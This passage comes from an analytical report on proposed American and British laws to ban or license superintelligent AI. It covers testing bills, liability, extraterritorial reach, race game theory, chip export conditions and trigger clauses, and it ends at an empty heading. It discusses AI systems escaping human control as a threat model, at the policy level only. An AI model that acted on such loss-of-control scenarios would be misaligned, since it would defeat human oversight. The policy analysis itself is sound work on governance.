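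### Testing and approval before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to put their AI systems through government testing before releasing them. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the testing programme, which would cover loss of control and use as weapons. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A developer that released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

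The bill would also require the department to send Congress, within about a year, a plan for permanent oversight, including options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill mentions nationalisation as one option. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has not passed either chamber.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's much longer draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, contains a similar programme. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, nobody could deploy an advanced system until its developer had complied with the programme's requirements. The draft would also make companies that pursue artificial general intelligence report their progress to a new federal institute once a year, which is too infrequent to give reliable warning when a developer is two months from the end of training.

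Both proposals require a developer to take part in the tests, but neither clearly lets officials block the release of a model that fails them. If the Energy Department found that a model could escape human control, the developer would already have complied by supplying the model. Congress would have the results and could pass another law, but the developer could sell the model in the meantime.

Licensing would let officials refuse permission. American drug law moved towards it in stages. The 1906 law mainly required honest labels. In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the Food and Drug Administration could seize it only because it was mislabelled, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety, but they could start selling after 60 days if officials did not object.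 Since 1962 they have had to wait for approval.

An AI licence could apply at the same two points as the Sanders–Casar bill, before development and before release. It matters more whether officials must prove that a model is dangerous or the developer must prove that it is safe. Officials who have to prove danger will usually have to grant the licence, because nobody can demonstrate what an unfinished system would do. If the burden is on the developer, nobody can get a licence for superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. The second kind of licence would work much like a pause, except that a regulator could end it for one company at a time, on evidence about that company's system.

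An AI regulator would have to judge superintelligence from theory and tests of weaker models, because it would have no equivalent of the drug trials that compare patients who take a medicine with patients who don't. Licensing also favours companies that can afford lawyers and long delays, which may leave the industry in fewer hands. This concentration matters less for superintelligence than for ordinary software, because only a few companies can pay for frontier training.

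### Liability for harm

Under a liability law, the developer decides whether to release a system, without any role for officials, and pays if the system causes harm. Section 10 of Blackburn's draft would let the federal attorney general, state attorneys general and private people sue over an AI system with a defective design, inadequate warnings or other dangerous defects. In the EU, a directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury or property damage from a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

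Liability works well for accidents that a company can afford, but not for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. A $20 billion precaution that removed the risk would prevent $100 billion in expected damage, but it would cost the developer more than it saved. The developer would have even less reason to take the precaution if the catastrophe would also destroy the courts, because it would then pay nothing.

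The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger harm the developer had risked. The developer would then pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe left it unable to pay. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and developers would dispute those estimates.

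Liability can also discourage safety teams from warning that a model may be superintelligent. A memo saying so would be very damaging evidence against the company in a later lawsuit, so lawyers might advise the team not to write it. For verifiers, by contrast, the FRONTIER Act would grant almost complete immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. That may help persuade firms to do verification, but their main reason to do it carefully would be the threat of losing a licence.

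### One warning under each law

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who learns of the warning | Who can stop the work | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Perhaps the auditor and a board committee | The company | Its own judgement |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | The emergency services office, perhaps months later | Nobody, unless the company's framework promises a halt | A breach of the framework |
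| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from 1 January 2027 | A state office | As in California | As in California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Passed | An independent auditor as well | The auditor cannot | The auditor can only report findings |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable | The Commission, if the model is meant for Europe | The Commission, but only on the EU market | Documents and its own evaluation |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | A licensed auditor and a federal agency | Nobody directly | A court could enforce the reporting and audit duties |
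| FRONTIER Act | In committee, under revision | The Commerce Department, and a verifier at the largest companies | The Commerce Secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Nobody, because the model is unreleased | Nobody until it earns enough | Not applicable before then |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Blackburn draft | Not passed | The Energy Department, if it asks | The department can delay release, not training | Failure to cooperate |
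| Licensing | Proposed in the Sanders–Casar bill | The licensing authority | The same authority, by refusing | Whatever proof of safety the law demands |
| Liability | EU directive applies from 9 December | Possibly nobody before a lawsuit | Usually nobody before the harm | Proof that a defect caused harm |

None of the laws already in force lets an official halt a training run merely because the company's own experts think the result may be superintelligent. Among the proposals, only the FRONTIER Act and licensing would allow this. The FRONTIER Act would let development continue until the Secretary finds an emergency, whereas a licensing law could forbid it from starting until the developer has shown that it is safe.

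### Whether reporting duties prepare for a stricter law

Supporters of disclosure can argue that a government has to understand the industry before it can regulate it more strictly. Registers would show who was training frontier models, incident reports would show how often developers lost control of them, and auditors would learn which tests predicted trouble. If a legislature then had only days to act after a serious accident, it could base a stop order on definitions and reporting systems that already worked.

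The drug example supports this. When Elixir Sulfanilamide began killing people, the Food and Drug Administration already had inspectors all over the country, and they recovered most of the medicine. Congress passed the stronger law the next year and had the same agency enforce it. But the inspectors acted only after people had died, and with a superintelligence, there might not be time to pass a second law.

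How much officials learn also depends on what the reports contain. *Congress moves at tech pace* summarizes the FRONTIER Act as letting the government "see a lot, but still only act on large events". California's reports go to an office that mainly handles earthquakes, fires and floods. Unless it hires people who understand frontier models, it might not know what to do with the safety team's warning.

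Opponents argue that reporting duties make dangerous work respectable. A company with a published framework and a clean audit can tell investors and voters that the government supervises its project, even if no official can stop it. Politicians who have passed an AI safety law may also feel they have dealt with the subject. The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks would go further, because a licensed verifier could certify that building a superintelligence was acceptable.

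That objection is strongest against laws that take away other powers in exchange for reports. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would restrict new state duties and leave federal officials with a single emergency procedure. The objection is much weaker against SB 53, which doesn't prevent California's legislature from passing a ban. There is little evidence yet that disclosure has reduced the demand for stricter rules, since the superintelligence bills and the FRONTIER Act all appeared within a year of SB 53's signing. The summer's incidents probably did more to prompt them than any report filed in California.

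Democrats are now trying to keep the reporting requirements while conceding less in return. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would leave stronger state laws in force. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act along similar lines and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet accepted the changes. Her new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, so officials would learn how much of a company's AI research is done by its own models.

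## Does a law in one country achieve anything if others do not follow?

An American ban could delay superintelligence by perhaps six months to a year even if no other country copied it, because American companies lead the field. A British ban would delay it by much less. Whether either country should legislate before others depends mainly on how likely developers are to lose control of such a system and how rival governments would respond.

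### Whose work the law would cover

Under clause 38 of ControlAI's British draft, people commit an offence only if a "substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in Britain. The clause doesn't define "substantial". Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, is based in London, but Google has data centres in many countries. Suppose London researchers designed a model and trained it remotely on chips in Iowa. The company would argue that nearly all the computation took place in America. A prosecutor could reply that a substantial part of the technical work is enough, because the clause joins the four kinds of step with "or".

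People abroad can also commit an offence if they direct, control or materially influence work in Britain, for example by approving its budget. But Britain's extradition treaty with the United States covers only conduct that is a serious crime in both countries. An executive who stayed in California would probably be safe from extradition unless American law banned the same work.

The draft excludes work done wholly abroad, so a British engineer could move to California and help build a superintelligence there without breaking British law. Parliament has gone further with other dangerous technologies. Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, a British national who makes a chemical weapon anywhere in the world commits a crime under British law. A similar clause on superintelligence would discourage British researchers from continuing banned work abroad, but it would not affect their foreign colleagues.

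A country's law can also apply to anyone who sells there, as the EU's AI Act does. The American bill seems to do the same. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese developer with American customers would presumably have to apply for one. Through such a rule, a country with a large market can influence foreign companies that sell there, but not a laboratory that keeps its model for its own use or an army that builds one.

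It is less clear whether the American ban would apply to American companies abroad. As Sanders and Casar summarize it, the ban would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence, but their summary does not mention where. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that federal statutes apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. If Congress left the point open, an American company could try to develop superintelligence in another country.

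### What a laboratory would have to move

A company that only needs to rent chips can relocate cheaply, because it can use chips in another country over the internet. Renting 16,000 chips for 90 days at £2 per chip per hour costs about £69 million. To escape the British draft, the company would probably have to move its researchers too. Even at £200,000 a person, moving 300 people would cost £60 million. Persuading them to go would be harder than paying for the move, since many have families and would need visas.

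The leading developers use far more chips than that, often at sites they have built or reserved years ahead. A replacement site needs a lot of electricity, about 140 megawatts for 100,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, but a determined company can build one quickly. xAI says it took 122 days in 2024 to set up its first 100,000 chips in Memphis, where it used an existing factory and brought in gas turbines.

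Few countries could offer a frontier developer enough power and money at short notice. The United Arab Emirates has both and is already building large AI sites with American companies, but it needs Washington's permission to import the best American chips. A company that left to avoid an American ban would be unlikely to get that permission. (Chip exports are also one of the tools a government can use to press other countries for similar laws.)

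Access to investors may matter as much as access to chips. Anthropic is heading for a stock market listing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If the company planned to move abroad to do work that was a crime at home, its lawyers would have to tell American investors, and few pension funds would buy the shares. Individuals have more freedom because a foreign laboratory could still hire people who broke the American law. Some of them could be banned from the AI industry for ten years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

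Relocation would therefore weaken a British law more than an American one, because a company leaving Britain could draw on American chips, investors and colleagues, while a company leaving the United States would lose much of what it needed to compete.

### Which countries have the compute and the developers

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total and is now more than a year old, so the true shares could be quite different. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gives a similar ranking, crediting American institutions with 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese ones with 15 and European ones with three.

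Britain has little computing power by comparison. Isambard-AI, the national supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 chips. If they were as fast as the 16,000 rented chips, it would need about 264 days to complete the training run that takes the rented chips 90 days. A British ban would mainly affect the people who work in London rather than computing hardware.

American developers' lead over everyone else limits how much time an American ban could gain. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the Americans stopped with a nine-month lead and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, the Chinese developers would catch up nine months later.

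| Country with a ban | Frontier developers affected | Probable delay if nobody follows |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | Six to twelve months |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba and others | None while American developers lead |
| Britain | Part of Google DeepMind | At most a few months |

The American figure could be too low, because Chinese developers learn from American models and research and might slow down without them. It could also be too high if an American ban made Chinese investors more confident and led American researchers to join Chinese developers.

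A ban can also reduce the number of projects that might cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are ten projects, each with an independent 5% chance of causing one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An American law that ended six of the projects would reduce it to 19%, while a British law that ended one would reduce it only to 37%. These figures assume that the remaining projects are no more dangerous than the ones that stopped, but the main objection to acting alone is that they would be more dangerous.

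### The race objection

President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported. If he is right, a country that bans superintelligence while its rival builds it may end up under the rival's power. Amodei (2026) partly agrees, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable.

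The sponsors and ControlAI reply that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control. Sanders asked in an interview whether people really wanted a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control", according to the Los Angeles Times. If such a system escaped, it would matter little whether the laboratory was in California or Beijing.

A simple game shows what the two sides disagree about. Countries A and B each decide whether to stop or race. If both stop, each scores 0. If one builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, that country gains 10 and the other loses 10. If the system escapes control, both lose 100. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first, so the gain of 10 and the loss of 10 cancel out on average.

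If the chance of losing control is 20%, A's expected score from racing alone is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. The other scores follow in the same way:

| What the countries do | A's score if the chance of losing control is 1% | A's score if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| A races and B stops | 8.9 | −12 |
| A stops and B races | −10.9 | −28 |
| Both race | −1 | −20 |

At 1%, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B stops, A scores 8.9 by racing and 0 by stopping. If B races, A scores −1 by racing and −10.9 by stopping. The same is true for B, so both race and score −1, although each would score 0 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a law in one country cannot solve it because the other country would take advantage of the law by racing.

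At 20%, A prefers to stop if B stops, because 0 is better than −12. But A still prefers to race if B races, because −20 is better than −28. This is an assurance game, in which each country will stop if it is confident enough that the other will too. With these numbers, A should stop if it thinks B is more than 40% likely to stop.

Legislating first can help in an assurance game. If country A passes a ban and country B believes that A will enforce it, B's best choice is to stop as well. At 1%, B's best choice would be to race, and A would have put itself at a disadvantage.

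### How dangerous a system has to be before stopping makes sense

Racing alone is worthwhile in this example only if the chance of losing control is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. The general formula for the threshold is:

gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe)

Someone who believed that the winner would dominate the world might put the gain at 50 instead of 10. This would raise the threshold to 33%, and racing would make sense despite a very serious danger. Trump's speech suggests a view of this kind. But someone who kept the gain at 10 and counted the loss of all future generations might put the catastrophe at 1,000, which would lower the threshold to about 1%.

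Daniel Castro of ITIF objects that a ban would sacrifice medical and economic benefits. Those benefits are a reason to build superintelligence, but a weaker reason to build it first. A new cancer drug from a Chinese laboratory would help American patients too, if China sold it to them. Castro's argument is therefore stronger against a worldwide ban than for a race.

The example also assumes that competition does not make the work more dangerous, but a laboratory that fears losing may skip tests. If having two countries in the race raised the chance of losing control from 20% to more than 28%, A would do better to stop even if B carried on. B would then probably win, but the reduction in danger would make up for that. This is the strongest argument for a ban in one country alone, and it is more plausible for the United States than for Britain, because few developers would feel less rushed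 if British ones stopped.

### Evidence on whether developers could keep control

Nobody can measure the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI advances generally and 10% when it was about a failure to control advanced systems. If stopping is the better choice above a 9% risk, the wording of the question alone would change the median researcher's best choice from racing to stopping. The answers also varied widely, and the researchers' knowledge of how to train models does not make them good at forecasting disasters.

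This summer's incidents are more direct evidence, but they involved weaker systems. Sponsors can argue that a more capable system would be harder to contain. Opponents can answer that faulty test setups are an ordinary engineering problem and that companies have now learned to avoid them.

Amodei believes that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but he has also accepted some commercial cost by moving the start of training for Anthropic's next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Anthropic will delay again if the improvements are not good enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A second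 delay would suggest that the problem is hard to solve even for a company that gave it extra time and staff.

A government that accepts the danger still has to convince its rival. Suppose Washington thinks the chance of losing control is 20% and bans superintelligence, while Beijing thinks the chance is 1%. By its own estimate, Beijing gains 8.9 by racing, so it has no reason to follow. Sharing test results and accident details could therefore be as important as passing the law. American companies would dislike publishing their worst failures, and Chinese officials might suspect that the warnings were meant to slow China down.

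### Evidence on how a rival would respond

The evidence on whether China would follow is mixed. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement shows that both governments can accept the same limit on AI, although neither had to give up anything it was known to want. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But there is no sign of a Chinese bill to ban superintelligence, and Chinese officials have reason to expect the United States to race, because its president says publicly that it will.

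American politicians disagree about whether a law must wait for an international agreement. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without one. The sponsors would not wait, although Sanders has urged Trump to work with Xi on limits that include a ban. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has asked for a narrower agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards".

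A ban would help the negotiators only if the other side believed it. China would have little reason to trust an American law that Trump opposed, because he would control the department that enforced it. China would also want to know whether the Pentagon had stopped its own work on superintelligence. The British draft, as written, binds the armed forces too, which would make Britain's promises more believable. But Britain has less to offer in return, because no other country fears that it will win the race alone.

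On 1–2 September 2026, all 20 members of the G20, including Britain and China, endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new regulatory bodies specifically for AI, according to the news site Forkast. The endorsement makes other countries less likely to quickly copy the American plan for a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is weaker evidence about whether they would copy a ban, because existing police and security ministries could enforce one.

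In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) argues for ControlAI that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". The British ban would take effect whether or not any other country agreed to one. The game supports Miotti's position if the danger is high and other governments recognise it. If they don't, Britain would still lose little national power from a ban, because it could not win a race to build superintelligent AI anyway, but it could lose much of its AI industry.

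### Laboratories that would slow down if others did

Several heads of AI laboratories say they face the same kind of problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, however, made their promises to pause conditional on safety, not on what competitors did.

A national law could solve the part of this problem that lies within one country. Amodei says American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so an American developer probably worries about other American developers at least as much as about Chinese ones. If Congress required all American developers to slow down, none would lose its place to another, whatever foreign governments did.

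Companies that act alone don't get this protection. While Anthropic was postponing its training run, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google may not have known about the delay, which Amodei announced only on 30 November. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, so few companies are likely to volunteer for a much longer one.

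Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. He would give up part of the American lead for safety, but not all of it. If each wait delayed progress by its full length and Chinese developers did not wait, two 90-day waits would erase a six-month lead. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

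Casar thinks that is not enough. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote after Amodei's essay appeared, and he called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". A waiting period would give people time to study each model before it was used to build another, but it would not stop a company from eventually reaching superintelligence. If the danger is high, slower development still ends badly unless researchers use the extra time to find a way to keep control.

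### Whether an early law would fix a bad definition in place

Another objection to legislating first is that lawmakers know less about superintelligence now than they will later, so an early law might define it badly and then be hard to change. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities became unacceptable. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argues more broadly for relying on existing rules. He said policymakers should not treat every new technology "as a first-of-a-kind policy problem".

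American law on email shows how long an early mistake can last. In 1986, when storage was expensive and people seldom left messages on a server, Congress let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. The rule soon stopped making sense because storage became cheap. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution required a warrant. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require one, but the Senate never passed the bill, so judges did more than Congress to correct the problem.

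A bad definition could also encourage companies to relocate. Suppose a company builds a system that outperforms people in most fields but could not threaten the British state. The American ban would cover it, but the British one might not, so the company could move the project to Britain. Countries that copied either definition would also copy its gaps.

Large companies might also influence the first definition to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals. He argued that established companies would get to write rules for laboratories with "armies of lawyers" and keep newcomers out. This risk is serious for a licensing scheme but smaller for a ban on superintelligence, because the established companies would also be barred from building it.

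The sponsors have partly answered the objection by letting officials update the American compute threshold and the British list of precursors, but officials cannot change the definition of superintelligence. According to TechRadar, Sanders intends to revive his bill in January, so he could still add a review date or a power to narrow the definition.

Congress could also avoid defining superintelligence. OpenAI has described limits on AI capability that would rise gradually as safety techniques improve. Amodei proposes letting officials stop training or deployment when a model reaches a given level of ability without matching safeguards. Either approach would let the rules change with the evidence. But someone would have to decide which safeguards were good enough, and a government that wanted to win a race could set the standard low.

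Waiting for a better definition makes sense only if there will be time to use it. A law that banned too much could delay useful medicines until Congress or Parliament corrected it, and judging by the email example, Congress might take decades. But if lawmakers waited and developers meanwhile built a superintelligence they could not control, no later definition would help.

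## How can a national law steer foreign policy?

A country that bans superintelligence takes less risk, and prevents more danger, if other countries ban it too. A statute can order ministers to negotiate for bans abroad, but courts can do little to enforce the order, especially against an American president. A statute may have more effect if it gives other governments more to gain from passing similar laws. It could deny chips to countries that don't, or promise a pause that starts once rivals have agreed to one.

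### Orders to negotiate

Part 5 of ControlAI's British draft would require the Home Secretary to "seek to secure" an international agreement that prohibits superintelligence worldwide, restricts precursors, and provides for inspections and enforcement. The agreement should also let more states join later and allow its members to take measures "to induce the accession of non-parties". The draft does not specify these measures, so they could range from aid to trade sanctions.

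The Home Secretary would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year, and report to Parliament annually on risks abroad and on progress towards an agreement. The first report would have to set out the government's negotiating objectives and assess the forums where it might pursue them. Publishing objectives can weaken Britain's negotiating position by showing other governments what it wants most, so the draft lets the Home Secretary put sensitive material in a restricted annex.

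It is odd to give this job to the Home Secretary, who is responsible for policing, and not to the Foreign Secretary. The only governments the draft names as ones the minister must engage are Britain's Five Eyes intelligence allies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). Talks with China would be at the minister's discretion, although a worldwide ban would be impossible without China.

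The American bill seems much less specific. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, it would make it "the international policy of the United States" to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls. The summary mentions no meetings, reports or deadlines. Congress often declares policies this way, and courts seldom treat such a declaration as an enforceable duty.

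### Whether a court would enforce the order

British ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, powers that the Crown holds without a statute. Parliament can restrict or direct those powers by passing an Act. For example, the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 required ministers to "seek to negotiate" an agreement that would let unaccompanied refugee children in the EU join relatives in Britain. Boris Johnson's government won a large majority in December 2019, and the next month Parliament replaced that duty with a requirement to publish a statement of policy.

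A more precise order worked better. In September 2019 the UK Parliament passed an Act that required Prime Minister Boris Johnson to ask the EU to delay Brexit and set out the wording of the letter he had to send. He sent it unsigned, with a second letter explaining why he thought a delay was a mistake. The EU granted the delay anyway.

A judge can easily tell whether a minister has sent a letter, but not whether the minister has tried hard enough to persuade China. In 2009 the Court of Appeal treated a statutory duty to end fuel poverty "as far as reasonably practicable" as a duty to make an effort, not to guarantee a result, and rejected a claim that ministers had broken it. A British court could therefore probably order a Home Secretary to hold the two meetings and publish the report, but it would enforce the duty to "seek" an agreement only if the minister did nothing. A minister who disliked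 the ban could comply by hosting the two meetings each year, making little effort to persuade anyone, and accurately reporting that nobody had agreed to anything.

The US Constitution limits what Congress can order in foreign policy. *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) concerned a company accused of selling machine guns to Bolivia in breach of a presidential embargo. Congress had authorised the embargo, so the Supreme Court did not need to decide who controls diplomacy, but it added that the president "alone negotiates" treaties and that Congress cannot intrude on the negotiations. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace in their passports. It declined to endorse the government's broadest claims of presidential power, which relied on *Curtiss-Wright*, but repeated that only the president can negotiate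 treaties.

A lower court has applied this principle to an order from Congress. In 1989 Congress told the Secretary of State to start negotiations as soon as possible on protecting sea turtles. An environmental group sued to enforce the order. In *Earth Island Institute v. Christopher* (1993), a federal appeals court ruled that judges could not make the executive negotiate.

The same law banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect turtles comparably, and the courts did enforce that part. Officials had applied the ban only to countries around the Caribbean and western Atlantic, but in December 1995 a trade court ordered them to apply it worldwide by the following May. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade, so Congress can control what crosses the border much more firmly than what diplomats discuss.

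### Denying chips to countries without similar laws

S. 4214, Sanders's bill to stop data centre construction, would apply a version of the shrimp rule to exports. Section 4 would require the Commerce Secretary to ban exports of chips, and of computers and other equipment containing chips, to any country without comparable laws. The ban would cover only hardware for AI data centres or for training or running models at scale, so companies could still export ordinary laptops. It would also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another.

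A foreign law would have to be comparable to the laws that Congress must pass before construction can resume, which cover subjects from approval of AI products before release to union jobs at data centres. But the export ban would start on the day S. 4214 became law, before Congress had passed those laws itself. Until other countries passed comparable laws, the Commerce Secretary would have to stop exports of AI hardware to almost all of them, including Britain and Japan.

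The condition is also poorly suited to preventing superintelligence. A country that banned superintelligence but let employers set data centre wages might not qualify. Another might meet every condition and qualify while letting a laboratory train a superintelligence for internal use, because approval is required only before release.

Section 4 restricts shipments but not remote use, so a company in an excluded country could rent chips in a country that qualified. The Trump administration is trying to close a similar gap in its controls on China. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a rule announced on 16 November requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. A comparable-law condition would give Malaysia a reason to pass an AI law, but this rule does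 not, because passing one would not lift the licence requirement.

How strong this reason is depends on how much a country needs American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it may buy, while it tries to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks China is probably "many years behind". If he is right, the condition would put heavy pressure on countries with no chip industry, such as the United Arab Emirates, but less on China, which already cannot buy the best chips and seems willing to do without H200s. President Trump has made a similar objection to cutting China off completely. "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," he said, as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers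 few results* (2026).

### The shrimp dispute at the World Trade Organization

India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the shrimp ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which rules on trade disputes between governments. American officials in practice approved only countries that made their trawlers use turtle excluder devices, grids that let turtles escape from the net. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country could restrict imports to protect turtles, but found that the United States had applied its restriction unfairly. S. 4214 would have most of the same faults.

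| Fault in the shrimp ban | Equivalent in S. 4214 | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries had to adopt essentially the American programme | Laws must be "comparable" on subjects as remote as union jobs | Accept any law that is equally effective at preventing superintelligence |
| Some countries had three years to adapt and others had four months | Nobody gets any time | Give every country the same notice |
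| The United States negotiated seriously with some countries only | No offer of talks | Offer talks to all affected countries before the ban starts |
| Countries could not put their case or get written reasons for a refusal | No procedure for deciding which countries qualify | Provide for applications, reasons and a review |

The United States then changed its guidelines to accept other methods of protecting turtles if they worked as well. Malaysia complained again, partly because the countries concerned had not concluded a treaty. In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States, holding that a serious, good-faith effort to negotiate was enough. A country can therefore impose a comparable-law condition without other countries' consent if the condition is flexible and the country has made a serious, good-faith effort to negotiate an agreement.

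Export controls may also conflict with WTO rules, which forbid most bans on exports as well as imports. The rules have an exception for measures necessary to protect human life, which would suit a condition about superintelligence better than one about union jobs. But a government that restricts chips would more likely rely on a separate exception for essential security interests. The United States maintains that every country may decide for itself when this exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, and another rejected an American security argument for steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022.

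The second ruling had little effect because the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 as a result of American vetoes on appointing judges. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, but no panel has ruled on the complaint. The main restraint on a condition like section 4 is therefore political. Malaysia could sell its shrimp elsewhere while it argued with the United States, but a country that loses its supply of chips has a strong reason to retaliate or to find a supplier outside American control.

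### Laws that wait for other countries

Dario Amodei has said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries slowed down too, according to the findings in S. 4214. A legislature could write a similar condition into law with a trigger clause, passing a pause now that would take effect only when other countries had passed theirs.

American states that join the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact pass a law promising their votes in the Electoral College, which formally chooses the president, to the candidate with the most votes nationwide. The law takes effect only when the members together hold 270 electoral votes, a majority. Maryland could safely join first, in 2007, because it would never have to act alone. When Maine joined in 2024, the members had 209 votes. The compact shows that a legislature will pass a law that depends on others, but that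 such a law can wait many years to take effect.

A trigger clause in the British bill might read: "The prohibition in section 7 comes into force 60 days after the Secretary of State certifies that the United States and China have each enacted a prohibition of equivalent effect, whether or not it is yet in force." The last eight words are essential because no ban would ever take effect if every country waited for the others' bans to be in force.

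The clause could set a threshold for countries' combined share of computing power instead of naming the countries. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States has about 75% and China about 15%. With those shares, a threshold of 70% would let an American law trigger the pause by itself, while a threshold of 90% would require laws in both countries. Naming the countries is simpler, because the shares are rough estimates that governments could argue about for years.

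A trigger can help even where an unconditional ban would fail. In the earlier example of two countries with a 1% chance of losing control, country B gains 8.9 if it races while A stops. If A instead promises to stop only if B does, B does better to stop, because both countries then score 0, whereas if B refuses, both race and score −1.

B might still pass the law and secretly carry on. If A noticed and started racing again, B would score −1. If the probability of A noticing is p, B's expected score from cheating is:

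8.9 × (1 − p) − p

This is above 0 unless p is more than about 90%, so A would need very good inspections. If the chance of losing control were 20%, B would have no reason to cheat, because it would score −12 by racing alone.

Someone also has to judge whether the condition has been met, and President James Madison got this wrong in 1810. Britain and France were at war, and both were seizing American merchant ships. Congress had promised that if one of them stopped, the United States would cut off trade with the other unless it stopped as well. Napoleon's foreign minister wrote that France was revoking its decrees against neutral trade. Madison believed him and announced that restrictions on Britain would return, but the French kept seizing American ships. The Supreme Court upheld the trigger in *The Brig Aurora* (1813), so Congress can still let a president decide whether such a condition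 has been met.

A country could protect itself against other countries' false promises to pause by having its own pause lapse after six months unless inspectors confirmed that the others were enforcing theirs. But a government that wanted to end its pause might then falsely accuse a rival of cheating. Parliament or Congress could reduce that danger by requiring published evidence and a vote before the pause lapsed.

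### Preparing the law before the treaty

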